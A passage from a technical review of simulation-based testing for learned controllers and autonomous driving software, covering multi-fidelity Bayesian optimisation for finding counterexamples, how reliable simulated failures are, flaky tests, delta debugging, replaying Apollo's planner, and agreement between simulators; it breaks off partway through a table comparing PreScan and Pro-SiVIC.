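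Running a scenario in the low-fidelity simulator still leaves some uncertainty about its high-fidelity margin. If the low-fidelity margin has a variance of 1, the gap has a variance of 0.19, and η = 0.9, then the high-fidelity margin has a variance of 0.9² × 1 + 0.19 = 1. The low-fidelity run removes the 0.9² × 1 term but leaves the 0.19, which is a standard deviation of 0.44 m. Only runs in the high-fidelity simulator can reduce this remaining uncertainty.

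The method chooses the next run by entropy search, but it divides each possible run's expected information gain by the computation the run takes and picks the highest result. In one of the environments, a high-fidelity run takes 20.8 times as much computation as a low-fidelity one. If the high-fidelity run would provide 0.8 units of information and the low-fidelity run 0.1, their scores would be 0.8 / 20.8 = 0.038 and 0.1, so the method would choose the low-fidelity run. After many low-fidelity runs nearby, another might provide only 0.02 units, and the method would switch to the high-fidelity simulator.

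If the chosen run gives a negative margin, the method records the run as a counterexample, along with the simulator that produced it. The loop then continues as in ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

The linear link is the weakest part of this model, and Shahrooei and colleagues acknowledge that it is often insufficient for complex systems. In a detailed simulator, a swerving car may pass comfortably until its tyres lose grip, when its margin drops abruptly. If the simpler simulator doesn't model skidding, its margin shows no drop. The gap term must then account for the whole drop. Because that term models changes as smooth, it will need several runs of the detailed simulator near the point where the tyres slip.

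Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues warn in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources* that multi-fidelity methods, which add cheap simulators to the search, sometimes cost more than ordinary Bayesian optimisation. This can happen when a simulator is misleading, because money is spent on runs that send the search to the wrong place and then on more runs to correct the mistake.

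### The earlier version with two simulators

The method first appeared in a smaller study, *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2022). It used two simulators and three tasks from OpenAI Gym, a library of small simulated control problems. The tasks were balancing a pole on a moving cart, building up a car's momentum to climb a hill, and landing a spacecraft on the moon. The researchers made the less detailed simulator either by adding random noise to the state of the detailed one or by rounding its values to two decimal places. They set the computing effort by hand, at 5 for a run of the detailed simulator and 1 for a run of the other.

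The new method used the detailed simulator about 10% to 24% less than ordinary Bayesian optimisation did, depending on the task and the kind of less detailed simulator. But the researchers counted counterexamples without reporting what share were real. Finding more counterexamples with the same amount of computation is less impressive if many of the extra ones are spurious.

The study also shows why severity should be measured separately. On the lunar lander, the lowest margin averaged −0.55 for ordinary Bayesian optimisation, compared with −0.49 for the new method with rounding and −0.36 with noise. The new method found more counterexamples with similar simulation effort, but its worst ones were milder.

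In the later study, Shahrooei and colleagues added a middle level of fidelity, tried more complicated driving tasks and checked the counterexamples. They also replaced the hand-set costs with a formula. The cost ratio between two simulators is the ratio of their running times multiplied by the similarity of their trajectories. If a detailed run takes 20 times as long as a fast one and the similarity is 0.9, the ratio is 18. A faster simulator that differs more from the detailed one therefore has a higher relative cost, which makes the method less likely to use it.

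The similarity measure, cosine similarity, is flawed because it compares the proportions of two trajectories and ignores their overall size. Two trajectories get a perfect score of 1 if every number in one is twice the corresponding number in the other. A pole could therefore tilt to 5 degrees in one simulator and 10 degrees in the other, and the two trajectories could still score 1, although only the 10-degree tilt breaks a 9-degree limit.

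### What low, middle and high fidelity meant

The later study used five environments. Shahrooei and colleagues built three versions of each by changing a few settings:

| Environment and requirement | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cart-pole:** keep the cart near the centre, its momentum low and the pole within 9 degrees of vertical | Force 10; noisy position sensor; values to 2 digits; 150 steps | Force 15; 6 digits; 300 steps | Force 20; better integration formula; 8 digits; 450 steps |
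| **Lunar lander:** stay near the centre without tilting or spinning too much | No wind; imprecise sensors; 200 steps | Wind 6; 400 steps | Wind 19.9 and turbulence; 800 steps |
| **Highway:** stay more than 0.5 m from cars ahead and behind | 11 updates per second; 23 cars; noisy sensors | 13 updates; 24 cars; less noise | 15 updates; 25 cars; no added noise |
| **Merge:** stay at least 5 m from the nearest car in the lane | Cautious traffic; noisy sensors | More assertive traffic; noisy sensors | Aggressive traffic that follows closely |
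| **Roundabout:** avoid getting too close to other vehicles | Polite drivers who change lanes slightly later | Less polite drivers | Drivers who ignore the inconvenience to others |

Some of these changes improve accuracy, such as the finer rounding and the better integration formula for the cart-pole. Others only change the task. The low-fidelity cart-pole is the standard version of the game. For the high-fidelity version, the researchers doubled the force from 10 to 20 to make the cart harder to control, which does not make the simulation more accurate. In the merge and roundabout environments, the versions differ mainly in how the other drivers behave.

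The results therefore show how well failures carry over from one set of conditions to another, which involves more than simplifying a single system. That is still relevant to driving, since real traffic may be more aggressive than simulated traffic. But the percentages are poor estimates of what happens when an engineer replaces, say, simulated laser data with true positions.

The high-fidelity runs are also longer, which makes it easier for a low-fidelity failure to count as real. A low-fidelity run ends at step 150, so it records a pass even if the pole would have fallen at step 300. When a requirement must always hold, a longer run can lower the margin but never raise it, so the high-fidelity runs have more chances to fail.

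Precision is generally higher when failures are common in the reference system. If 60% of all scenarios fail there, a tester who picks scenarios at random will get a reliability percentage of about 60% without using a simulator. A useful comparison would include the share of random scenarios that fail in each high-fidelity environment. Shahrooei and colleagues do not report this share, so it is hard to tell how much of the lunar lander's high score comes from its strong wind.

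### What they found

For each method and environment, Shahrooei and colleagues ran five experiments. Each experiment averaged 150 tests, and each test was a search of 200 iterations, making 750 searches in all. They compared ordinary Bayesian optimisation in the low- or middle-fidelity simulator with multi-fidelity searches that used two or three simulators. The average reliability percentages were:

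| | Low only | Middle only | Low and high | Low, middle and high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 33.6 | 36.7 | 59.3 | 63.7 |
| Lunar lander | 64.1 | 60.5 | 93.8 | 93.8 |
| Highway | 11.2 | 11.6 | 25.7 | 23.2 |
| Merge | 59.6 | 12.9 | 94.4 | 80.8 |
| Roundabout | 18.6 | 23.4 | 66.4 | 73.9 |

The researchers summarise the improvement as about 26% for the cart-pole, 30% for the lunar lander and 12% for the highway, but these are percentage points. On the cart-pole, the share of failures that were real rose from 33.6% to 59.3%, which is a gain of 25.7 points but a relative increase of about three quarters. On the highway, the share more than doubled with two simulators, but about three in four failures were still spurious.

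Adding the middle simulator raised reliability by 4 points on the cart-pole and 8 on the roundabout. Shahrooei and colleagues attribute the cart-pole gain to the middle simulator's better counterexamples, because 27% of the runs moved there from the low-fidelity simulator. This can explain only part of the gain. When searched alone, the middle simulator was 3 points more reliable than the low-fidelity one, so moving 27% of the runs should add less than 1 point. The rest may come from a better model of the gap between simulators.

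The middle simulator made no difference on the lunar lander, where it closely resembled the low-fidelity one. On the highway, reliability fell by 2 or 3 points. The researchers suggest this was partly because the search made fewer high-fidelity runs, 8.6% of the total instead of 10.6%. They add that the model becomes less trustworthy as the number of inputs grows, and the highway has nine.

Merge also has nine inputs, and there reliability fell by almost 14 points, even though the three-simulator search made half of its runs in the high-fidelity simulator. The middle simulator probably caused the drop. When it was searched alone, only 12.9% of its failures were real, compared with 59.6% for the low-fidelity simulator. The middle simulator's traffic settings lie between those of the other two, so a simulator can evidently produce less reliable failures even when its settings are closer to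 the reference.

The multi-fidelity searches also reduced the average cost of finding a real counterexample. Compared with ordinary Bayesian optimisation in the high-fidelity simulator, the savings were:

| | Two simulators | Three simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 32.4% | 49.5% |
| Lunar lander | 65% | 69% |
| Highway | 26% | 18% |
| Roundabout | 70% | 61% |

For merge, Shahrooei and colleagues report computational savings of 2.7% with two simulators and 58% with three, but they probably have these the wrong way round. Their figures for the relative computation each simulator needs and its share of runs imply that an average run took 44% as much computation as a high-fidelity run with two simulators, and 83% as much with three. They also say the three-simulator search needed a lot of computation because it used the higher-fidelity simulators so often.

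These savings come from runs that take less computing time. For the same number of runs, searching only the high-fidelity simulator found more real counterexamples in every environment except the lunar lander. The reported savings also include the adjustment for similarity, so a 50% saving is not exactly a 50% saving in computing time. It is unclear whether the researchers counted the computing time needed to rerun low-fidelity failures to check them. If a search finds four failures for every real one, those checks could use up much of the saving.

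The researchers also tried TuRBO-1, a form of Bayesian optimisation that searches a limited region around the best scenario so far, widening the region after a run of improvements and narrowing it after a run of attempts that bring none. Using only the high-fidelity simulator, it found the most counterexamples on the cart-pole, highway and merge. On the highway it also needed less computation per counterexample than the three-simulator search. But a search that stays in a small region can easily collect many versions of the same failure, and the count does not distinguish these from separate faults.

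### How much of the gain comes from the counting

The high-fidelity simulator was also the reference system, so any failure found in it automatically counted as real. Shahrooei and colleagues appear to include these failures in their percentages, because they divide by all the counterexamples that a search identified and, in explaining the highway result, treat high-fidelity runs as raising the percentage. This gives multi-fidelity searches an advantage over a search of the low-fidelity simulator alone, even if the failures from their low-fidelity runs are no more likely to be real.

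The size of this advantage can be estimated. On the cart-pole, the two-simulator search made 23.3% of its runs in the high-fidelity simulator. Suppose runs in both simulators were equally likely to fail, and low-fidelity failures were still real 33.6% of the time. The reliability percentage would be

0.233 × 100% + 0.767 × 33.6% = 49.1%

More than half of the 26-point gain would then come from mixing in failures that needed no checking. If high-fidelity runs failed about twice as often as low-fidelity ones, mixing in those failures would account for the whole gain. On the highway, failing 1.6 times as often would be enough.

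This explanation is less plausible in other environments. It would require high-fidelity runs to fail 10 times as often as low-fidelity runs on the roundabout, 13 times as often on the lunar lander and almost 70 times as often in merge. Such large differences are hard to believe, so the low-fidelity runs in these environments probably did produce better counterexamples. In merge, if both kinds of run failed equally often, about 94% of the low-fidelity failures must have been real, compared with 59.6% in a search of that simulator alone. Separate figures for the percentage of each simulator's failures that were real would show whether the low-fidelity counterexamples did improve.

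The merge result also shows that the reliability percentage depends on the search as well as the simulator. If a simulator has one region of real failures and one of spurious failures, a search that collects 90 failures from the real region and 10 from the spurious one scores 90%. A different search of the same simulator might collect mostly spurious failures and score 10%.

Testers can also change the percentage by deciding which failures to report. In a simulator whose errors are typically 0.7 m, a failure with a margin of −0.1 m could easily be a safe scenario that the simulator got wrong, while one with a margin of −1.5 m is less likely to be. Discarding failures with margins near zero should raise precision, but it will lower recall because some of them are real.

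*Joint Falsification and Fidelity Settings Optimization for Validation of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), a theoretical analysis, goes further in changing the simulator by treating its settings as something to optimise. An inner loop searches for the lowest margin under the current settings, and an outer loop adjusts the settings to bring the simpler simulator closer to the detailed one. The reliability percentage could change during the search, since each adjustment gives the inner loop a different simulator to explore.

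### A controller that learned in the reference system

Shahrooei and colleagues trained each controller in the high-fidelity simulator, which probably made the lower-fidelity simulators look less reliable. The cart-pole controller learned with a force of 20. Each push in the low-fidelity version is half as strong, so if the pole falls because of the weaker push, the failure is spurious.

Engineers often work in the opposite direction, training a controller in a simulator and then moving it to a physical machine, as with the robot arm. Failures that the simulator misses are then the greater concern, and those it finds may be more likely to recur on the machine. The percentages from the five environments therefore don't predict what share of simulated failures would recur on hardware.

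The 750 searches make the averages fairly stable for the controllers tested, but they don't measure how much the results would vary with different controllers. If training happened to produce a cart-pole controller with one large weakness that appears in every version of the game, almost any search would find real failures. Another controller could have weaknesses that appear only when the force is low. Measuring this variation would require training several controllers for each environment and repeating the searches.

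### How certain a percentage is

Suppose a tester reruns 100 counterexamples in the reference system and 60 fail again. If the results are independent, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of 60%. Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples, gives an interval of 50% to 69%.

But counterexamples from a guided search are rarely independent. Suppose the 100 counterexamples come from five regions, with 20 in each. In one region, for example, the pedestrian sets off late, and in another the car approaches unusually fast. If all 20 failures in a region depend on the same simulator behaviour, they will all be real or all be spurious. The tester has then learned about only five cases, three of them real, and the interval for 3 out of 5 is 23% to 88%.

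Most lists will fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians handle similar problems by calculating an effective sample size. If each region contains m counterexamples and the results within a region have a correlation of r, then n results provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. For 100 results in five regions of 20, this gives:

| Correlation within a region | Effective number of results | 95% interval for 60% |
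|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% to 69% |
| 0.1 | 34 | 43% to 75% |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 31% to 84% |
| 1 | 5 | 23% to 88% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes about two thirds of the information. With so few regions, the wider intervals are themselves approximate.

The right interval depends on what the tester wants to know. If a search produced 1,000 counterexamples and the tester reran 100 chosen at random, the interval of 50% to 69% is right for the share of real failures *on that list*, however many regions they came from. If the list held only 100 counterexamples and the tester reran them all, the share is exactly 60%, apart from any scenarios whose verdict changes from run to run. The wider intervals are for predicting the result of another search, which may reach different regions.

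Repeated runs of the same search can find very different numbers of failures. Sorokin and colleagues ran their search of the pedestrian crossing in CARLA six times and found between 32 and 150 failures per run, with an average of 76. If every test had failed independently with the same probability, about 95% of searches would have found between 61 and 91 failures, but three of the six fell outside that range.

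A large number of real failures can also come from very few faults, so counting them can favour a search that finds fewer kinds of failure. In the same experiment, a search that used a statistical model to skip some simulations found an average of 164 real failures at the crossing, more than twice as many as the ordinary search. But they covered only 11% of the clusters of similar behaviour, compared with 60% for the ordinary search.

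A tester who can run only a few checks should first group the counterexamples by region, then rerun at least one from each in the reference system. If several from the same region give the same result, further checks are more useful in other regions. "Failures from three of five regions recurred" is less impressive than "60 out of 100 failures recurred", but it gives a better idea of how much the tester knows. A region whose failures do not recur may still be worth checking again, because a slightly different scenario nearby might fail in the reference system.

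## Whether the same test fails again

A counterexample that passes in the reference system might also have passed if the tester had rerun it in the original simulator, so the pass doesn't by itself show that the failure was spurious. A test is **flaky** if its verdict changes between runs of the same scenario and software. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated car that drives round a stationary vehicle and comes up to another one waiting at a red light. In 16 of 20 simulations, the car stopped behind the waiting vehicle. In the other four, it pulled up alongside, turned left across the vehicle's path and hit it.

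Repeating a test cannot establish whether a failure is real or spurious. If a simulator's brakes are too weak, the car may hit the same pedestrian in every run, though a real car would stop in time. If a real car's computer occasionally takes too long to recognise a pedestrian, a simulator that reproduces this delay will show a real but flaky failure, with a collision in some runs and not in others.

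Rerunning a test in the same simulator exposes random errors but not systematic ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 safe scenarios, the search had an 88% chance of reporting a false failure. If the simulator makes a new random error in every run, that false failure has only a 0.2% chance of recurring in a rerun. But if the simulator makes the same error each time it runs that scenario, for example by making one bend too slippery, the false failure always recurs, and the tester needs the reference system to expose it.

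### Where the variation comes from

Engineers add some randomness to simulators on purpose. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, gives the examples of a virtual laser scanner that loses some of its weaker readings and simulated drivers who choose their actions according to probabilities measured on real roads. This randomness comes from a random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. A tester who records the seed can repeat the run.

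However, a fixed seed shows only one of the possible outcomes. Suppose a simulated pedestrian hesitates in one run out of 50, and the car then hits them. With a fixed seed, the test will probably pass every time. Testers should use many seeds to look for failures and a fixed seed to reproduce one.

The system under test may make random choices too. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) studies a program from the lift manufacturer Orona that decides which lift should answer each call. The program uses a genetic algorithm, which makes random choices, so it can send a different lift each time the same test is run, even though the lift simulator is deterministic. AI agents built on language models can also vary, because the model usually picks each word at random from several likely ones.

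Unintended variation is harder to control. Simulators run several jobs at once, such as moving the vehicles and drawing the camera images, and these may finish in a different order each time. Order affects even simple sums because computers round after each step. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A difference this small is usually harmless, but it can determine whether a simulated driver who is about to change lane does so.

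The developers of game engines such as the one CARLA uses may care more about fast graphics than exact repetition. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, 2025) cites experiments in which Chance and colleagues repeated six scenarios at a T-junction in CARLA and found that the paths of vehicles and pedestrians varied by centimetres. According to Osikowicz and colleagues, this work confirmed that simulators built on game engines cannot avoid some variation.

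Another cause is scheduling the simulator's work by the real clock instead of the simulated one. Suppose the simulation keeps running while the car's software decides whether to brake. If a busy computer takes 0.1 seconds longer than usual, a car at 11.2 m/s travels another 1.1 m before braking. Many simulators have a synchronous mode, which completes all the tasks for one time step before starting the next. This should remove the problem, but implementation mistakes can bring it back.

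The driving software also has timing problems. Huai and colleagues tested Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Its modules run separately and exchange messages. One estimates the car's position, another predicts where other road users will go, and a planning module uses the latest messages to choose a path. The planner always chooses the same path when it gets the same messages. But a message that arrives just before the planner starts work in one run may arrive just after it starts in the next, so the planner uses an older position or prediction. Apollo has the same design when it drives a real car, so this variation can also occur on the road, though the delays may differ.

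To find out when runs begin to diverge, Osikowicz and colleagues recorded the sensor data and driving commands at every 0.05-second time step. All 220 of their CARLA scenarios varied between runs, and in 217 of them the difference appeared in the first three sets of sensor data. They conclude that most of the variation starts with the way CARLA sets up a scenario, and that fixing this could make the simulator much more repeatable. But the other three scenarios began identically and still diverged after about half a second, so a better set-up might only delay the differences.

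The same researchers report that the similarity between two CARLA runs falls below 10% within 12 seconds. This sounds worse than it is, because they multiply together the similarity scores for every set of sensor data and every command. There are 480 of these in 12 seconds, so even if each pair scored 99.5%, the result would be

0.995⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 0.09

Small differences between runs matter only if they change the outcome. In one motorway scenario, a neighbouring car sometimes accelerated past the car under test before cutting in, causing a severe collision that stopped the car under test. In another run, the neighbouring car stayed further back. The cars still collided, but at a lower relative speed, and the car under test recovered and finished its route.

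### How often results change

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, run a scenario several times, measure its safety margin in each run, and define two kinds of flakiness. **Soft flakiness** is the difference between the highest and lowest margins. A scenario has **hard flakiness** if its margin is above the failure threshold in at least one run and at or below it in another, so the verdict changes.

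Suppose three runs of a pedestrian crossing give margins of 0.4 m, 0.1 m and −0.2 m. The soft flakiness is 0.4 − (−0.2) = 0.6 m, and the scenario is also hard flaky. If the margins were 6.0 m, 5.1 m and 5.6 m, the soft flakiness would be greater, at 0.9 m, but every run would pass.

Amini and colleagues studied five combinations of simulator and driving software, using CARLA and BeamNG, another widely used driving simulator. In one CARLA scenario, the car narrowly avoided a bicycle in one run and hit it in another, and both runs looked realistic. In a different scenario, the car drove normally in one run but in another veered off the road for no apparent reason, entered a car park and crashed into a building. A tester would have good reason to suspect the simulator in the second scenario.

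Osikowicz and colleagues use a looser definition in both their studies. They run each scenario ten times and call it flaky if the *number* of violations of any requirement differs between runs. A scenario with one collision in some runs and two in others is flaky, although a pass-or-fail oracle would fail it every time. They tested MetaDrive, a lightweight driving simulator, as well as CARLA.

| | Tests | What counts as flaky | Share that are flaky |
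|---|---|---|---|
| Amini and colleagues | Random scenarios in five set-ups | The verdict changes | 1% to 74% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues, 2025 study | 128 scenarios in CARLA | The number of violations changes | 31.3% |
| | 200 scenarios in MetaDrive | The number of violations changes | 0% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues, later study | 220 scenarios in CARLA | The number of violations changes | 43.6% |
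| | 1,000 scenarios in MetaDrive | The number of violations changes | 0.3% |
| Huai and colleagues | 658 Apollo scenarios that ended in a collision on the first run | The collision is missing from at least one of nine reruns | 28.4% |

How often tests are flaky depends heavily on the driving task. Amini and colleagues found the fewest flaky tests in a set-up where the car only had to keep its lane. A car that reaches a bend 10 cm late on an empty road still takes it in much the same way, but in traffic the same delay can mean that a gap has closed. MetaDrive's low rates may have a similar explanation, since its scenarios had no pedestrians or cyclists and a different neural network drove the car.

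The rise from 31.3% to 43.6% doesn't show that CARLA became less repeatable, because the later study used different scenarios and newer driving software as well as a newer version of the simulator. Both figures probably understate how many scenarios can give different results from run to run, since ten runs may all happen to agree. A scenario that fails in 5% of runs has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of passing all ten.

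Sometimes the oracle gives different results across runs even though the car drives the same way. In the 2025 study's most flaky scenario, a bug let the car drive through a street barrier in every run, but CARLA's collision sensor recorded from zero to five collisions. A tester who watched recordings of the runs would have seen the same fault each time.

Collisions with other vehicles were among the violations that varied most in both studies. The counts for most other requirements hardly changed, and Osikowicz and colleagues conclude that testers can check these requirements reliably in CARLA. That may be too generous, because a count also stays the same when the violation never happens. If a car never hits a pedestrian in any run, this is no evidence that pedestrian collisions would be repeatable if they occurred.

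Flakiness also lowers the reliability percentage. In each of Huai and colleagues' nine reruns, between 564 and 598 of the 658 collisions recurred (86% to 91%). If a tester had used an exact copy of the simulator as the reference system, the reliability percentage would have been about 88%, and the other 12% of collisions would have looked like spurious failures. Testers should measure this baseline before they attribute spurious failures to a difference in fidelity.

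Some collisions were flakier than others. Of the collisions, 471 (72%) recurred in all nine reruns, whereas only 32% (0.88⁹) would have done so if each had the same 88% chance of recurring every time. The other 187 were much less predictable, with between 93 and 127 of them recurring in any one rerun.

### What a rerun adds

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 scenarios once each. Ten *persistent* scenarios fail in 90% of runs, and 990 *occasional* ones fail in 2%. The tester should expect

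10 × 0.9 = 9 persistent failures

990 × 0.02 = 19.8 occasional failures

Only 9 / 28.8 = 31% of the failures come from persistent scenarios. The tester now reruns every scenario that failed and keeps those that fail again:

10 × 0.9² = 8.1 persistent

990 × 0.02² = 0.4 occasional

About 95% of the remaining failures are persistent. This takes only 29 extra runs, because the tester doesn't repeat the scenarios that passed.

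The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If another program is slowing the computer down, two runs made one after the other may have the same delay, so the second adds less information. Running the repeats at different times or on different machines reduces this problem.

A tester can also run each scenario five times and choose how many failures to require. The table shows the chance that a scenario meets each requirement:

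| Chance of failing in one run | At least one failure in five | At least three | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.6% | 0.008% | Almost 0 |
| 20% | 67% | 6% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 80% | Over 99.9% | 94% | 33% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 99% | 59% |

Counting a scenario as failed if any of its runs fails makes rare problems easier to find, but it also inflates the count. Amini and colleagues compared running random scenarios once with running each one several times and keeping its lowest margin. The repeated runs revealed between 12 and 888 more failures, depending on the set-up. Part of this increase is inevitable, because every scenario had more chances to fail. A comparison between two search methods is therefore unfair unless both use the same number of reruns.

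Estimating the failure probability of a single scenario takes many runs. If a scenario fails in 3 of 10 runs, Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 60%. The tester should also leave out the run that first revealed the failure. Suppose a search finds one of the occasional scenarios from the example above, which fail in 2% of runs, and four reruns then pass. Counting all five runs gives an estimate of 20%, which is ten times too high, because the tester would not have rerun the scenario if the first run had passed.

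To reduce reruns, Amini and colleagues trained machine learning classifiers to predict from one run whether a test is hard flaky. In the three set-ups they tried, the classifiers had F1 scores of 85%, 82% and 96%. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 100%. The classifiers beat a simpler method that runs each test at least twice and looks for a change.

Two runs are a weak check for flakiness, because if a scenario fails 20% of the time, the two verdicts differ only 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. A classifier that detects flakiness also requires reruns, to label its training tests as flaky or stable, so it is worth training only if the tester has many more tests to check in a similar set-up.

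### What a strict filter discards

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) points out that testers have few remedies for flakiness beyond discarding flaky tests. Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2022) discarded flaky lane-keeping tests in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, according to Amini and colleagues. One way to do this is to require five failures out of five, but that filter discards two thirds of the scenarios that fail 80% of the time and 41% of those that fail 90% of the time.

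This may be acceptable if an engineer wants a few dependable failures to debug, but it is a poor way to judge risk. In the example of 1,000 scenarios, those that fail only occasionally cause 19.8 of the 28.8 expected failures, or 69%. If these failures are real and the scenarios are equally common on the road, discarding them removes most of the danger from the results. A fleet that meets a situation 1,000 times a day and fails 2% of the time has 20 failures a day, far more than it would have from a situation that nearly always ends in failure but arises once a year.

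Occasional failures may come from glitches in the simulator, like the car that drove into the building. Rerunning the test in the simulator can't show whether they do. The tester has to look at what caused the failure, or run the scenario repeatedly in the reference system and compare how often it fails there and in the simulator.

Single runs are a bad basis for that comparison. If a scenario fails 80% of the time in one simulator and 75% in another, the simulators nearly agree. But one run in each will give opposite verdicts

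0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 35%

of the time. It is better to record that a scenario failed in, say, 8 runs out of 10 than to label it as a failure or throw it away.

Repeating every test may take too long, so Osikowicz and colleagues recommend a trial before the main experiment, with at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each. At five minutes per run, the trial takes at least 25 hours. If the results vary a lot, the tester can set aside time for more reruns.

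### Shrinking a flaky test

A failing test can be long. One lift simulation that Valle and colleagues used covers a whole day and thousands of passengers, although only a few passengers may matter to the failure. **Delta debugging** automatically removes the parts of a test that aren't needed to make it fail. It splits the test into parts, then tries each part alone and the test with each part removed in turn. If a shorter version still fails, the method continues from that version. Otherwise it splits the test into smaller parts. It stops when the failure disappears whichever single element is removed.

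The standard method runs each shorter version once, which can give the wrong result if the test is flaky. Suppose the method removes a passenger who has nothing to do with the failure, and the remaining test fails in 60% of runs. There is a 40% chance that the single run passes, and the method then keeps the passenger. The method may also discard the cause of the original problem if it removes a passenger who matters and an unrelated failure happens to occur.

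Valle and colleagues therefore run shorter versions several times, group the resulting failures by type, and check statistically whether the original failure still occurs. Doing this for every version would take too long, so their faster method tries a reduction first, repeats the runs only when necessary, and stores intermediate versions. Another variant looks for stable states of the simulated environment from which to start the shortened test.

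They tried these methods on the lift program and on a small wheeled robot in Gazebo, a robot simulator. The robot's results vary because of the simulator's physics, message delays between programs, and the time the robot's neural network takes to process an image. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. This makes sense if the discarded parts added variation. For example, a robot's position at a difficult bend will vary more between runs if it drives for five minutes first than if it starts just before the bend.

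The method favours versions that happened to fail often, so some of the apparent improvement could be luck unless the tester measures it with fresh runs. Shortening a test may also remove events that usually prevent the failure, so a shortened test that fails 95% of the time doesn't show that the original situation is that dangerous.

### Replaying the planner alone

Huai and colleagues avoid the variation in Apollo's message timing by rerunning only the planning module. Their tool, DeFT, records the messages that Apollo's modules exchange during a full simulation, then infers which ones the planner used to choose each path. A message sent after the planner published a path cannot have influenced that path. Among the earlier messages of each type, the newest is the most likely to have been used, and the planner never goes back to a message older than the last one it used. DeFT feeds the reconstructed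 messages to the planner and checks whether it chooses the same path again.

Eight existing test generators produced the 6,158 scenarios that led to the 658 collisions. The planner had chosen 231,463 paths in the original runs, and DeFT reproduced 97% of them exactly. Rerunning the full scenarios reproduced fewer than 1% exactly, although many more were close. DeFT also reproduced the faulty path behind each of the 658 collisions every time, and took 44% to 78% less time than full reruns to reproduce failures.

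DeFT reproduces a bad decision, not necessarily a collision. It doesn't run the rest of the driving software, so it cannot show how often the planner will receive those messages or whether another module will correct the mistake. If the simulator gave the planner a false position for another car, every replay will include that error, and the resulting failure will recur even though it is spurious.

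Replay is most useful for finding and repairing a fault in the planner. An engineer can change the code and immediately see whether the planner still chooses the dangerous path. But the new path may not be safe, and the recorded messages don't show how other road users would react to it. The engineer still has to run the full simulation repeatedly after the repair. If the car failed in 20% of runs before the repair, it would have to pass 14 in a row before the chance of the unrepaired car doing the same fell below 5% (0.8¹⁴ = 0.044).

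## Agreement between different simulators

A failure that recurs in every run may still come from a fixed error in the simulator, such as brakes that are too weak. A simulator from another developer may not contain the same error, so a tester can run the scenario there too. This helps most when there is no reference system to check against. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues note in *Two is Better Than One* (2023) that a faithful simulation of one vehicle can take up to five years to develop. Manufacturers outsource much of their testing to smaller companies, which have no access to such simulations and use general-purpose simulators instead.

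Two simulators **agree** on a scenario when both report a pass or both report a failure, and the agreement rate is the share of scenarios on which they agree. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* calls a failure **simulator-agnostic** if it recurs in another simulator with equivalent capabilities. The paper uses three simulators and assumes that a failure in all three is a real defect in the driving software. This assumption could be wrong if the simulators share the same errors.

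### Independent and shared errors

Suppose 100 of 1,000 scenarios would fail in reality. Each simulator shows 80% of these real failures, and it also wrongly fails 10% of the 900 safe scenarios. If the simulators' errors are independent, the second simulator repeats only a tenth of the first one's spurious failures:

| Simulators in which the scenario must fail | Real failures | Spurious failures | Share that are real |
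|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Two | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| Three | 51 | 0.9 | 98% |

The price is that the list of real failures shrinks from 80 to 51, because every added simulator misses some.

The gain comes almost entirely from the simulators' errors being independent. If the second simulator had a 55% chance of failing a safe scenario that the first had wrongly failed, the two would share about 50 spurious failures instead of nine, and only 64 of the 114 failures on the shorter list (56%) would be real. That is nine percentage points more than with one simulator, for twice as many runs.

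Different simulators are likely to share some errors. *Simulator Ensembles* uses three simulators, BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. Udacity and Donkey both run on the game engine Unity and treat the car as a rigid body, while BeamNG models it as masses joined by springs, so the body can bend. A fault in Unity could therefore affect both Udacity and Donkey, and both could miss a failure that depends on the car's body flexing.

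Testers also make simulators more alike so that they can compare them. Biagiola and colleagues gave their simulators the same asphalt, the same white and yellow lines and the same flat green surroundings. Otherwise, a neural network might fail in one simulator only because the grass was a different colour. But if the real car has trouble with wet asphalt, every simulator will miss it, and their agreement on a pass will be very weak evidence that the real car would pass too.

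### Two commercial simulators

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison of two simulators, PreScan from Siemens and Pro-SiVIC from the French company ESI. They tested PeVi, an industrial system that detects pedestrians ahead and warns the driver but does not brake. They kept the scene as simple as they could, with a straight road, no buildings and one pedestrian crossing from the right. An evolutionary search varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting position.

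They ran the search 40 times in each simulator and kept ten scenarios from each run, which gave 400 per simulator. In all of them, the pedestrian came within 1 m of the car or the time to collision fell to 0.5 seconds or less. If PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian, the scenario counted as a safety violation. The researchers then ran each simulator's 400 scenarios in the other one:

| | Found in PreScan, rerun in Pro-SiVIC | Found in Pro-SiVIC, rerun in PreScan |
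|---|---|---|
| Violations in the first simulator | 229 | 236 |
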